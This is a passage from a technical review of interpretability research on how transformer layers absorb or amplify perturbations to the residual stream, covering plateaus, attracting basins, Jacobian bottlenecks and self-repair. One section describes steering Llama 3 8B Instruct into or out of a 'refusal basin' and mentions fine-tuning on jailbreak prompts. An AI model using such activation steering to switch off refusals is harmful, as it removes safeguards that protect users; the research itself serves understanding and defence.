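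Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore compared feature directions with mixtures of them. They estimated a direction for gender, for example, by averaging the difference in activations between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They rotated the stream at layer 2 towards each direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the stream near the last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that moves the stream near the last layer by more than a threshold. For each pair of directions, they found the largest movement each could produce and set the threshold at half the smaller one.

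Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for two directions, and α the angle for a mixture of them. A second angle φ sets the proportions, from the first direction alone at 0° to the second alone at 90°. The researchers fitted the exponent p in

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

If p is 2, only the overall size of a push matters, once each direction is scaled by its sensitivity. If p is above 2, a mixture needs a larger push than either direction alone. As p grows without limit, each direction gets an independent threshold.

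For the directions of wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.40. To see how large an effect this is, take two equally sensitive directions, so that α₁ = α₂, and mix them evenly, so that φ = 45° and cos φ = sin φ = 1/√2. The equation becomes

2 · (sin α / (√2 · sin α₁))^p = 1, so sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

For p = 2.4 this ratio is 2^(1/12), or about 1.06, so the mixture needs a push about 6% larger, measured by the sine of the angle. If either direction alone breaks the plateau at 30°, the mixture breaks it at about 32°. If the two directions had completely independent thresholds, the mixture would need a push 41% larger, so the measured preference for pure directions is slight.

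It is consistent, however. The table shows the results for several kinds of direction.

| Directions | How the researchers obtained them | Median p | Mean p (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between prompts matched on one concept | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| SAE | Most active features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into candidate features | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
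| MELBO | Search for directions with a large effect on later layers | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Random difference | Average difference between unrelated prompts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Random | Random draw | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| PCA | Directions in which activations vary most | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

The random differences are the most demanding control because they also come from real activations and differ from the contrastive directions only in lacking a shared concept. The contrastive result also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. As the researchers turned contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

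A value of p above 2 is important for the theory because, with p = 2, the response depends on a weighted sum of squares. In a stream with d entries, such a sum can single out at most d directions, which is too few if the model has more than d features. The true value of p may be higher than 2.3, since contrastive directions only approximate the model's own features. In a small network built to remove noise, whose true features the researchers knew, p was between 3 and 3.4. It dropped to 2.3–2.6 when they tested directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones.

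Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this pattern feature-specific error correction, but they also offer two other explanations for plateaus. Models might have learned to resist small disturbances in general, for reasons unrelated to interference. Or normal activations might lie on a curved surface within the space of possible streams, with later layers returning any stream that leaves it. Neither explanation requires features to be fixed directions. They argue that the difference in p would still show that models treat some directions specially. Preliminary attempts to find features by searching for directions with a high p failed, so a high p alone doesn't identify a feature.

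### Attracting basins

Plateau experiments show that the output barely changes. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) examines what layers do to the stream itself. Its spherical probe takes all the points on a circle centred on zero that passes through an activation, so every point has the same length. The probe runs each point through one or more layers and measures norm growth and speed. Norm growth is the stream's length after those layers divided by its length before them. Speed is how far the result moves for a small step around the circle. The layers pack neighbouring points together where speed is low and spread them apart where it is high.

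The researchers compared natural activations with synthetic ones in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Some synthetic activations were random vectors of a typical length. Others were made by shuffling the values of each entry across many natural activations, or were drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations as natural activations.

Natural activations generally became somewhat longer at each layer, while the shuffled and bell-curve activations became shorter at many layers. A layer can shorten an activation only by adding a vector that points partly against it, which is unlikely to happen by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. At each model's best layer, norm growth alone distinguished a natural activation from a bell-curve one in 96.5–99.7% of comparisons.

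As synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth rate approached that of natural activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the synthetic activations gradually returning to the region where natural ones lie. Similar growth is only indirect evidence of a similar location, but their maps of individual activations also support this interpretation. In Llama, a random vector moved almost immediately into the low-growth area that surrounds natural activations. A shuffled vector eventually reached the small peak within that area where natural activations usually are.

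The natural region has internal divisions. When the researchers drew a circle through two natural activations, they found low speed around each and a barrier of high speed between them. Pairs of synthetic activations shared one low-speed area with no barrier. Finlayson and colleagues call the low-speed areas attracting basins. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result earlier, finding that activations assembled from sparse-autoencoder features lacked the plateaus of real ones.

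Basins would make later layers absorb some changes and amplify others. Two streams in the same basin end up relatively close together, while two streams on opposite sides of a barrier move further apart, even if both started near the barrier.

Finlayson and colleagues looked for basins connected to refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They computed a direction associated with refusing by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Along this direction, many tokens in the model's answers had two basins. The activations fell into one basin when the model was answering "Why is the sky blue?" and into the other when it was refusing to explain how to poison someone. When the researchers pushed the activation at the first token of its answer to a harmless request into the refusal basin, the model refused the request, and the activations at later tokens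 fell into the refusal basin without further pushing.

This is a case study of a few prompts. The persistence may also be partly due to the text already written, because a model that has written the opening words of a refusal is likely to continue it.

A larger test, on 10,000 tokens of English web text, added a vector that points from English to Chinese activations, which often makes the next token Chinese. With the best fixed strength, the model produced a non-Chinese token 8.18% of the time. When the researchers adjusted the strength for each token so that the stream landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin, that rate fell to 6.61%. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that basins help determine the effect of adding a vector.

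### The decay of an injected vector

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, computed vectors for concepts such as "origami" and "betrayal", added them to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tracked the effect from layer to layer. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed streams returned towards 1, and the component of the disturbance along the added vector shrank exponentially.

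The shrinking component is stronger evidence than the cosine similarity, which can rise simply because the norm of the residual stream grows with depth. The researchers hadn't changed any weights, so the component can shrink only if later layers respond by adding output in the opposite direction.

But the vector can fade while its effects remain in other directions or at other tokens. Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. With an injection at layer 2, the model answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. In a version with five sentences, the disturbed sentence gained the most attention in all 32 heads of the next layer. Other tokens could therefore pick up information about the injection before the vector faded.

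Injecting a vector at layer 11 or later left the model's accuracy at chance or below. The researchers attribute this both to having too few layers left to turn the disturbance into an answer and to those layers weakening it. The shortage of layers seems the better explanation, because a vector injected late has fewer layers in which to decay than one injected early.

### Recovery while writing

These effects all occur as a stream passes from layer to layer, but a model can also recover in a different way, over the course of a written answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics while adding the direction of an unrelated feature to the stream at every generated token. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while steering it towards "body positions". It began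 with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better answer, even though the steering continued.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 trials. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it misses any recovery that happens without one.

Much of this recovery comes from the model rereading its own text. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the same off-topic text as the start of its own answer. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model, so the text alone can trigger a restart.

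It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after it restarts. The researchers kept up the push and scored the relevance of the model's text out of 100. It scored 8.7 with no earlier text to build on, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of suitable length, and 54.5 after the model's own restarts. The wording of the correction might provide better context than an ordinary passage, or internal mechanisms might help the model resist the push. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, so it provides little evidence about whether later layers cancel the push within a single token's computation.

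### Which fine-tuned changes should survive

None of these researchers tested whether later layers pull back a change made by fine-tuning. If the layers do, the outcome should depend on where the perturbation δ moves the residual stream. A small δ keeps the stream on the same plateau, so later layers with their original weights should absorb most of the effect on the output. A somewhat larger δ should also fade if it moves the stream to a state that ordinary text never produces, or if it changes many features by a small amount each.

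A δ that carries the stream across a boundary should persist, because later layers then process the stream like any other activation in the new region. They may even enlarge the difference from the original model. Reducing δ slightly would restore the old behaviour only if it brought the stream back across the boundary.

The same weight change could therefore alter the model's answer to some prompts and not others. A small shift might be enough to change the answer if a request already puts the model close to refusing, but it would make no difference to a request far from the boundary between answering and refusing. Because plateaus become clearer with each layer, a small change in an early layer should fade more than the same change near the output.

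Fine-tuning can add to the perturbation at many layers, so changes that would each fade alone might together push the activations across a boundary. The prediction also depends on whether fine-tuning shifts activations along feature directions, to which later layers respond most readily.

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the output is right, so on most training prompts the new weights should move the residual stream across a boundary. On unfamiliar prompts, they may move it too little to cross one, and the model would then behave much as it did before.

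## The view that later layers enlarge small changes

Plateau experiments measure how far the stream has to move before the output changes. Other researchers start with changes almost too small to record and ask by what factor each layer multiplies them. They treat the layers as successive time steps of a physical system such as the weather, where a slight initial difference can grow until it changes the outcome.

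### Multiplying Jacobians

A layer's Jacobian J turns a small perturbation δ into Jδ. J is the sum of the identity matrix, which passes δ on unchanged, and a second matrix, which describes the layer's response. After L layers, the perturbation is

J_L · … · J₂ · J₁ · δ

Suppose the stream has only two entries. The first layer multiplies a change in the first entry by 1.5 and a change in the second by 0.8. The next layer multiplies them by 1.4 and 0.5. A change of 0.1 in the first entry grows to 0.15 and then to 0.21, while the same change in the second entry shrinks to 0.08 and then to 0.04. If both entries change by 0.1, the result is (0.21, 0.04), which is about 1.5 times as long as the original change and points mostly in the direction of the first entry.

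In a real model, each layer also mixes the entries, so a perturbation changes direction as it grows or shrinks. This makes its growth harder to predict from any one layer.

### Growth with every eigenvalue below one

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches, shrinks or flips without turning it, and the eigenvalue is the factor. If every eigenvalue is smaller than one in size, applying the matrix over and over shrinks any vector towards zero. But the vector may grow first. Consider a layer that turns a change (x, y) into

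new x = 0.5x + 2y
new y = 0.5y

Both eigenvalues of this layer are 0.5. A change of (0, 1) has length 1. One such layer turns it into (2, 0.5), which has length 2.06. The length is 2.02 after two layers, 1.51 after three and 0.63 after five.

The growth comes from the term 2y, through which the layer reads from one direction and writes to another. Such temporary growth is possible only if the matrix is non-normal, meaning that it lacks a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. A normal matrix with the same eigenvalues would have halved the change at every step.

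Transformer layers are likely to be non-normal, because a neuron usually reads from one direction and writes to another. A transformer also has few layers, so a change that would eventually die out may still be growing when it reaches the output.

### Jacobians of three trained models

Fernando and Guitchounts looked for such growth in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They took the stream at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages and averaged each layer's Jacobian over the passages. They then calculated all the eigenvalues of each averaged Jacobian (4,096 per layer in Llama and OLMo). About 98% came in complex pairs, each of which describes a rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. A random matrix of this size would have about 99%, so the figure is not informative by itself.

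A more useful measure is self-alignment, the overlap between the 64 directions a layer is most sensitive to and the 64 directions it sends them into. It equals 1 if the two sets coincide, as in a symmetric matrix, and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. In Llama, it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. Early layers therefore mostly rotate the changes they respond to most, while late layers mostly stretch or shrink them without rotating them. A separate measure of non-normality, which is 0 for a normal matrix and close to 1 for a strongly non-normal one, falls from 0.91 to 0.47 over the same range.

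Llama's middle layers are non-normal enough to enlarge some changes, even though only 17–30% of their eigenvalues have a magnitude above one. Based on the eigenvalues alone, we would expect these layers to mostly shrink changes.

Late layers look nearly symmetric because their response is weaker relative to what they pass on unchanged, so the near-symmetry doesn't mean that their attention heads and MLPs work differently. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity matrix, leaving only each layer's response, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every depth.

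To find out what training contributes, the researchers repeated the analysis on OLMo with its initial random weights:

| Average self-alignment in OLMo | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| After pre-training | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

Late layers are nearly symmetric before any training, so their near-symmetry comes from the architecture. Training makes the early and middle layers rotate changes much more, which produces most of the difference between them and the late layers.

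### A bottleneck for small changes

Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the Jacobians to get the effect of a small change at one layer on the final stream. They summarized each product by its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that share most of the total gain. If σᵢ is the gain of the i-th direction and pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ², then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank was 436 for Llama's last layer alone, but 6.7 for all 32 layers together. It was 5.9 for Gemma's 42 layers and about 42 for OLMo. OLMo with random weights had an effective rank of about 326, so training creates most of the bottleneck.

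The researchers conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions survive to the end. But effective rank compares gains with one another, so it cannot show whether the remaining directions shrink. If one direction grows tenfold and another keeps its length, the effective rank is 1.06 even though neither has shrunk.

A bottleneck can also make random changes grow. Suppose changes along seven of 4,096 directions grow a hundredfold and changes along the rest stay the same size. A random change's component in those seven directions is about 4% of its length, because √(7/4096) ≈ 0.04. The whole change therefore becomes a little over four times as long, while a change along one of the seven directions becomes a hundred times as long.

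Non-normality was the main cause of the bottleneck. The researchers split each Jacobian into a part that holds its eigenvalues and a non-normal part, then rescaled the non-normal part. Removing it raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling it lowered the rank to 2.5. As they restored it, the overall size of the product grew by several orders of magnitude, as expected from temporary growth. Replacing the non-normal part with random numbers of the same overall size gave an effective rank of 216, so the structure that training gives this part matters as well as its size.

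The growth is still much less than the product of the layers' largest gains. In Llama, the directions to which a layer is most sensitive overlap no more than chance with those in which the previous layer writes most strongly. In trained OLMo, the overlap is about twice the chance level, which is still small.

These Jacobians describe a single token with no others in its context, so they leave out any growth that happens when attention heads at later tokens read the change. Averaging over passages before multiplying also cancels some of the stretching that varies between passages. The result applies only to changes small enough for a layer to act on them almost linearly.

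### Tracking a small change through the layers

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, avoided the first two limitations by running a whole model on real prompts. They added tiny random vectors to the embedding of a token in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 28 layers, and measured the size of the perturbation after each layer. The perturbation grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off through the middle of the model and shrank in the last layers. Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, behaved the same way.

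In the middle layers, the size of the perturbation was proportional to its initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. Doubling the initial perturbation therefore multiplied the later one by about 1.99. An exponent of 1 would mean that the layers act exactly like a product of Jacobians.

The researchers also found that, at every layer, both the MLP and the attention heads enlarged changes along their most sensitive direction. On average, the MLPs also enlarged changes in random directions, except in the first few layers. The maximum gain of attention grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens, because one altered token can affect many others.

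These gains apply to the normalized stream, however. For RMSNorm without its learned constants, the Jacobian is

(1/S) · P

where S is the number by which normalization divides the stream, and P removes the part of the perturbation that points along the stream itself. If S is 4 and an MLP has a gain of 2, its response to a perturbation is at most half as long as the perturbation. A gain above 1 in an MLP therefore doesn't guarantee much growth in the stream.

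This helps explain why the perturbation shrank towards the end of the model even though the MLPs' gains were highest there. Because the perturbation shrank, the last layers' response must have pointed partly against δ. Jaca and colleagues suggest that the last layers discard differences as the model settles on its next token. Whatever the reason, their evidence for amplification comes from the early layers, and the late layers in the same experiment absorbed part of the change.

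### From a latent change to different text

Jaca and colleagues made a tiny change to the prompt and let the model keep writing. In about 90% of pairs of runs, both runs at first produced identical tokens, and the distance between their streams sometimes even shrank. Then the model chose a different token in one run, and the two texts quickly diverged.

Attention carries the change from token to token. When the researchers let each token attend only to itself, the texts never diverged. With an intermediate window, the perturbed prompt could fall outside it before any token had changed, and the texts then never diverged. With a larger window, they diverged after a delay.

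Most of the visible divergence therefore comes from feeding a different token back into the model, not from growth within a single pass through the layers. A test that compares only the next token or short answers can miss a change that alters a long answer.

### Growth of the stream itself

The residual stream vector also grows in length as it passes through a model, which affects how much a perturbation matters. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. Qwen's growth averages about 4% per layer over its 36 layers.

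Such growth doesn't require later layers to add anything very large. When a layer adds F to a stream h, the new length follows from

|h + F|² = |h|² + 2h·F + |F|²

If F is at right angles to h, the middle term is zero. An output 29% as long as the stream then lengthens the stream by about 4%, since √(1 + 0.29²) ≈ 1.04.

One plausible reason for the growth is that it lets a model override old information. Components receive only the normalized stream, so they cannot easily subtract the exact amount needed to cancel an earlier write. Writing new information at a larger scale makes the earlier write matter less without cancelling it.

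Some published figures for this growth are not usable. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a hundredfold increase for Llama-3.2-1B, from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31, but that model has only 16 layers. Averages over all token positions can also mislead, because the norm at the first position, which holds a marker for the start of the text, can be large enough to hide the growth everywhere else. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the norm at that position peaks at layer 2, at 310 times the usual level.

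Given the growth that Dhor and Chen measured, a change that makes up 5% of the stream early in Qwen3-8B-Base makes up only about 1.1% at the end, unless later layers add to it. If the stream grows similarly in Jaca and colleagues' models, a perturbation that levels off in absolute size is already shrinking relative to the stream.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) links the growth of the norm to earlier work on a "curse of depth", in which the Jacobians of deep layers approach the identity matrix and the layers contribute little. This agrees with the weak response that Fernando and Guitchounts found in late layers. Such layers would mostly pass a perturbation on without absorbing or amplifying it much.

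### Proportional responses and plateaus

Jaca and colleagues found that the response was proportional to the size of the change, while plateau experiments find almost no response until the change reaches a threshold. The two kinds of experiment differ in nearly every respect:

| | Jaca and colleagues | Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim |
|---|---|---|
| Size of change | Length of about 0.0004 | Rotation by tens of degrees |
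| Direction | Random | Features, mixtures of features and random directions |
| Where they made the change | Embedding | Layer 2 by default |
| Where they measured it | After every layer | Second-to-last layer by default |
| Models | Two, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters | Six others, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters |

The most important difference is the size of the change. Rotating the stream by 30° moves it by about 52% of its own length. Jaca and colleagues made far smaller changes, with a total length close to the smallest difference that 16-bit numbers can record in a typical single entry of the stream. When the changes were smaller still, the response no longer depended on the size of the initial change and stayed at a level set by rounding.

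A response can be proportional at small sizes and still form a plateau. For example, later layers might triple changes of length 0.01 and 0.1, to 0.03 and 0.3, but enlarge a change of length 10 twentyfold, to 200. The response to the two smaller changes is exactly proportional, but both results look like zero on a graph that runs up to 200.

The exponent of 0.993 confirms that the changes were small enough for Jacobians to describe them. It is not evidence for amplification or against plateaus, because nearly any smooth function responds proportionally to a small enough change, whether its slope is 3 or 0.3. The evidence for amplification is that the perturbation grows in the first layers.

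The effect of a change also depends on its direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that changes along the most responsive directions they tested altered output probabilities up to 70 times as much as changes along the least responsive ones. A bottleneck would produce such differences. Fernando and Guitchounts found the bottleneck in Llama-3.1-8B, the same model in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus.

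We don't yet know how much a small change along a given direction grows in a model with a clear plateau. Answering this would require keeping the model, layer and direction fixed while varying the size of the change from a tiny fraction of the stream's length to about half of it.

Measured gains can be misleading when the change is extremely small. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) compared changes of size 0.1 with changes of size 10⁻¹⁰. At 0.1, changes in the directions with the largest gains in the Jacobian grew most, as expected. At 10⁻¹⁰, changes in all directions grew by similar and very large factors. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so a change this small either disappears or is rounded to a step that may be many times larger. Dividing the later difference by 10⁻¹⁰ then gives an enormous gain that comes more from rounding than from what the model has learned.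 Reports of extreme sensitivity are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the change.

### The lack of a general theorem

No general theorem establishes whether the product of gains grows or shrinks in a trained transformer. The best-developed theory concerns networks with random weights. As Jaca and colleagues recount, theorists showed that small differences in simple random networks either die out or grow exponentially with depth, depending on the scale of the weights. Residual connections make both processes slower than exponential. But training changes the weights in ways these theories don't predict, including the rotation in early layers and most of the bottleneck.

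Another approach uses the Lyapunov exponent, the standard measure of chaos in physics, which is the average growth rate of a small difference over an unlimited number of steps. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses the theory of these exponents to interpret Jacobians averaged over tokens. A transformer, however, has only a few dozen layers, each with its own weights. In the earlier example of a non-normal layer, the exponent is ln 0.5, or about −0.69 per layer, which indicates decay, but after three layers the change is still 1.5 times its original length.

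Exact results exist for single steps. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that when a weight edit removes part of an attention head's output, the response of the MLP in the same layer equals a term proportional to the removed output, plus an error that grows at most with the square of that output's size. This formula is accurate for one MLP and small edits, but it doesn't determine whether the responses of thirty layers add up or cancel. That depends on the trained weights, the input and the direction of the edit.

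### How large fine-tuned changes are

If this view applies to fine-tuning, a small weight change in an early layer could have a large effect, provided it moves the residual stream along one of the few directions that later layers amplify strongly, while a change of the same size along other directions might have little effect. Two models could also give identical answers to short prompts but different answers to long ones.

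The difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version can grow across layers even if later layers don't amplify earlier changes. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the shift in average activations stays below 1.0 for most of the layers and then exceeds 12 in the last five. But the last layers may be adding new changes instead of enlarging earlier ones. The residual stream also has its largest norm in those layers, so the same relative change produces a larger absolute difference.

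Evidence from other models suggests that early and late shifts are partly independent. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The average shift did not grow steadily with depth. The shifts fell into an early group and a late group. Correlations were 0.53 to 0.65 within a group and close to zero between groups. This counts against simple enlargement, in which the late shift would resemble the early one. Later layers could still have amplified the early shift while changing its direction.

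A more basic doubt about applying the Jacobian results is that fine-tuning may change activations too much for them to hold. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes activations as highly stable because their cosine similarity before and after fine-tuning stays above 0.96. For training on jailbreak prompts, it was 0.98 at layer 22. A cosine similarity of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of about 11°, and rotating a vector by that angle without changing its length moves it by 20% of its length. This change is far larger than those Jaca and colleagues tracked, and it is within the range where plateau experiments find that the response can stop being proportional to the change.

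The same study found much larger differences in the features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from the activations. In a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity of these features fell from 0.87 at layer 7 to 0.56 at layer 22. The autoencoder switches a feature on only above a threshold, so a modest shift in the activations can change which features are active. The model's later layers may not be as sensitive to that shift, because they receive the activations rather than the autoencoder's features.

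## Is compensation a response to damage or a coupling that was always there?

McGrath and colleagues described the Hydra effect as "a form of adaptive computation", in which some layers change what they do because another has failed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing adapts. In their account, the model's weights fix how strongly a later unit opposes an earlier signal, and an ablation only leaves that unit with less signal to oppose.

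Rushing and Nanda had already found neurons that behave this way, but thought self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues think there is one, and that self-repair looks noisy because ablation doesn't control how much of the signal is removed.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues asked models whether statements are true or false. They worked with pairs of statements that differ in one detail, as "The Louvre is in Paris" and "The Louvre is in Rome" do. Suppose that a neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. The midpoint, m = 4, reflects what the two statements share, and the difference between them carries the verdict. If an experimenter replaces the activation with some value v, the dose is

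λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where Δ is the activation on the other statement minus the activation on the current one. For the true statement, Δ = 3 − 5 = −2, so λ = v − 4. For the false statement, Δ = 2 and λ = 4 − v.

| Replacement | Value of v | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal run) | 5 or 3 | +1 | +1 |
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation from the other statement | 3 or 5 | −1 | −1 |
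| Average over a dataset, here 4.5 | 4.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 | +4 |

A dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 fully inverts it. Zero ablation does neither in this example, because an activation of 0 is far beyond the neuron's usual value for a false statement and so produces an exaggerated "false" signal on both statements.

Mean ablation has an average dose of 0 if the dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose varies from pair to pair. Its magnitude becomes large when the two activations in a pair are almost equal, because Δ is then small, and it reached 5.1 in the experiments. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which prompt supplies the replacement activation. If the original statement is true, a replacement from another true statement gives a dose near +1 and changes little, while one from a false statement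 gives a dose near −1.

### Measuring a later unit inside an altered model

To find out how a later unit responds to the dose, Ahmad and colleagues placed one intervention inside another:

1. Run the model on one statement with the upstream neuron at a chosen dose. Record the margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer words minus that of the wrong ones.
2. Run the model on the other statement with the upstream neuron at the same dose, and save the later unit's activation.
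3. Repeat the first run with the saved activation in the later unit, and record the margin again.

The later unit's contribution, E, is the fall in the margin between the first and third runs. E is positive if the unit supported the correct answer and negative if it opposed it. The upstream neuron has the same value in both runs, so its direct effect cancels out. At a dose of 0, the upstream neuron also has the same value on both statements, so any contribution that remains must come from information that reached the later unit by another route.

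### The affine law

Ahmad and colleagues found that, between doses of +1 and −1, a unit's contribution roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution at a dose of 0, and the slope γ is its coupling to the upstream signal. A unit is a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning it works against the signal, and a relay if its slope is positive, meaning it passes the signal on.

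A hypothetical unit with own = 0.9 and γ = −3 follows the same rule, E = 0.9 − 3λ, at every dose λ. In the normal model, λ = 1 and E = −2.1, so the unit opposes the correct answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes 0.9, and at full inversion (λ = −1) it contributes 3.9. An experimenter who compared only the first two values would see the unit switch from opposing the correct answer to supporting it, and might wrongly conclude that it had changed roles to repair the damage.

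The same unit could also make repair look noisy. Under resample ablation, its contribution would stay the same if the replacement came from a statement of the same kind and rise by 6 if it came from the opposite kind. This might explain some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda found, but nobody has checked it on their data.

The sign of "own" also matters. The invented unit can supply part of the answer without the upstream signal, so in that sense it is a backup. A unit with a negative "own" still opposes the correct answer after the signal is removed. It helps only when the signal is inverted far enough, because it then opposes a wrong signal. "Own" was negative for all four units that Ahmad and colleagues chose as their main examples, one from each model. Removing the signal reduces these units' opposition but doesn't make them supply a replacement.

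### Results in four models

The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each, one or two neurons were responsible for 53–57% of the model's verdict. The researchers then searched the weights for units that promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong", and fixed the list of units before changing any doses.

Of the 81 listed units that the upstream neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Among the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

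The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the response at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines predicted these new values with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model (1 would be perfect). A gentle curve through the same three points had only about a sixth of the squared error. The researchers also selected the 68 units by testing only whether the slope was nonzero, not whether the response was straight.

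The case against repair requires the response to begin as soon as the signal weakens, rather than only after it fails. The response need not be perfectly linear. The averages show this early response, but each is taken over hundreds of pairs. If a unit switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair, its average response could still rise smoothly.

The weights provide further evidence that the coupling exists before any ablation. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction that an upstream neuron writes with the directions that each later unit reads. The closer the match, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. But the match doesn't distinguish counterweights from relays, and it predicts a unit's effect in the normal model about as well as it predicts the slope.

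The law fails for most units beyond full inversion, where the response flattens. Summed over the true and false statements, one Gemma neuron that promotes the word "wrong" contributed −2.1 in the normal model and about +1.1 at full inversion. At a dose of −7 it contributed +3.9, less than half of what the straight line predicts.

The results also come from one task, with the answer read at one token. Because the researchers chose units with recognizable vocabulary, the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other units. It is therefore unclear how much of the self-repair seen in ordinary text comes from counterweights.

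### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on the GPT-2 Small circuit that Wang and colleagues had mapped. They made pairs by swapping the names in each sentence, and used two of the three name mover heads as the upstream signal. These two could influence ten heads in the circuit. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Two others hardly responded. The last had a nonlinear response, which became linear when the researchers also controlled the copy-suppressing head between it and the name movers.

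The copy-suppressing head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. This is unsurprising, since its opposition was already known to weaken when the name movers are missing, and the dispute is about the backup heads instead.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studies how much the effect of one component depends on the state of the others. In an independent experiment, it measures how much each head helps GPT-2 Small choose the right name, first in the intact model and then with all three name movers ablated. The table shows these results next to the slopes. Head 10.7 is head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero.

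| Head | Role | Slope in the dose experiment | Change in the head's effect after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Copy suppression | −0.89 | +1.52 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.13 | +0.60 |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.08 | +0.26 |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.02 | +0.07 |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.02 | 0.02 at most, in either direction |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.01, not reliably different from 0 | +0.10 |
| 10.1 | Backup | 0.00, not reliably different from 0 | 0.02 at most, in either direction |

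The heads fell in nearly the same order in both experiments, and those with steeper slopes generally changed more when the name movers were removed, as we would expect from a fixed coupling. The sizes are not directly comparable because the experiments used different prompts and measures. Head 11.2 went from hurting the answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24), much like the invented unit above.

Head 10.6 is the exception. It hardly responded to the graded doses, yet its effect grew after the name movers were ablated. This is weak evidence for a switch that only damage triggers, because the growth is small and Ahmad and colleagues found reliable slopes in all ten heads when they used a different version of their measurement.

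Damage doesn't always lead to compensation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the heads outside the circuit together add 1.44 to the correct name's lead when the circuit is intact, but reduce it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated.

### Ablation results that fit both views

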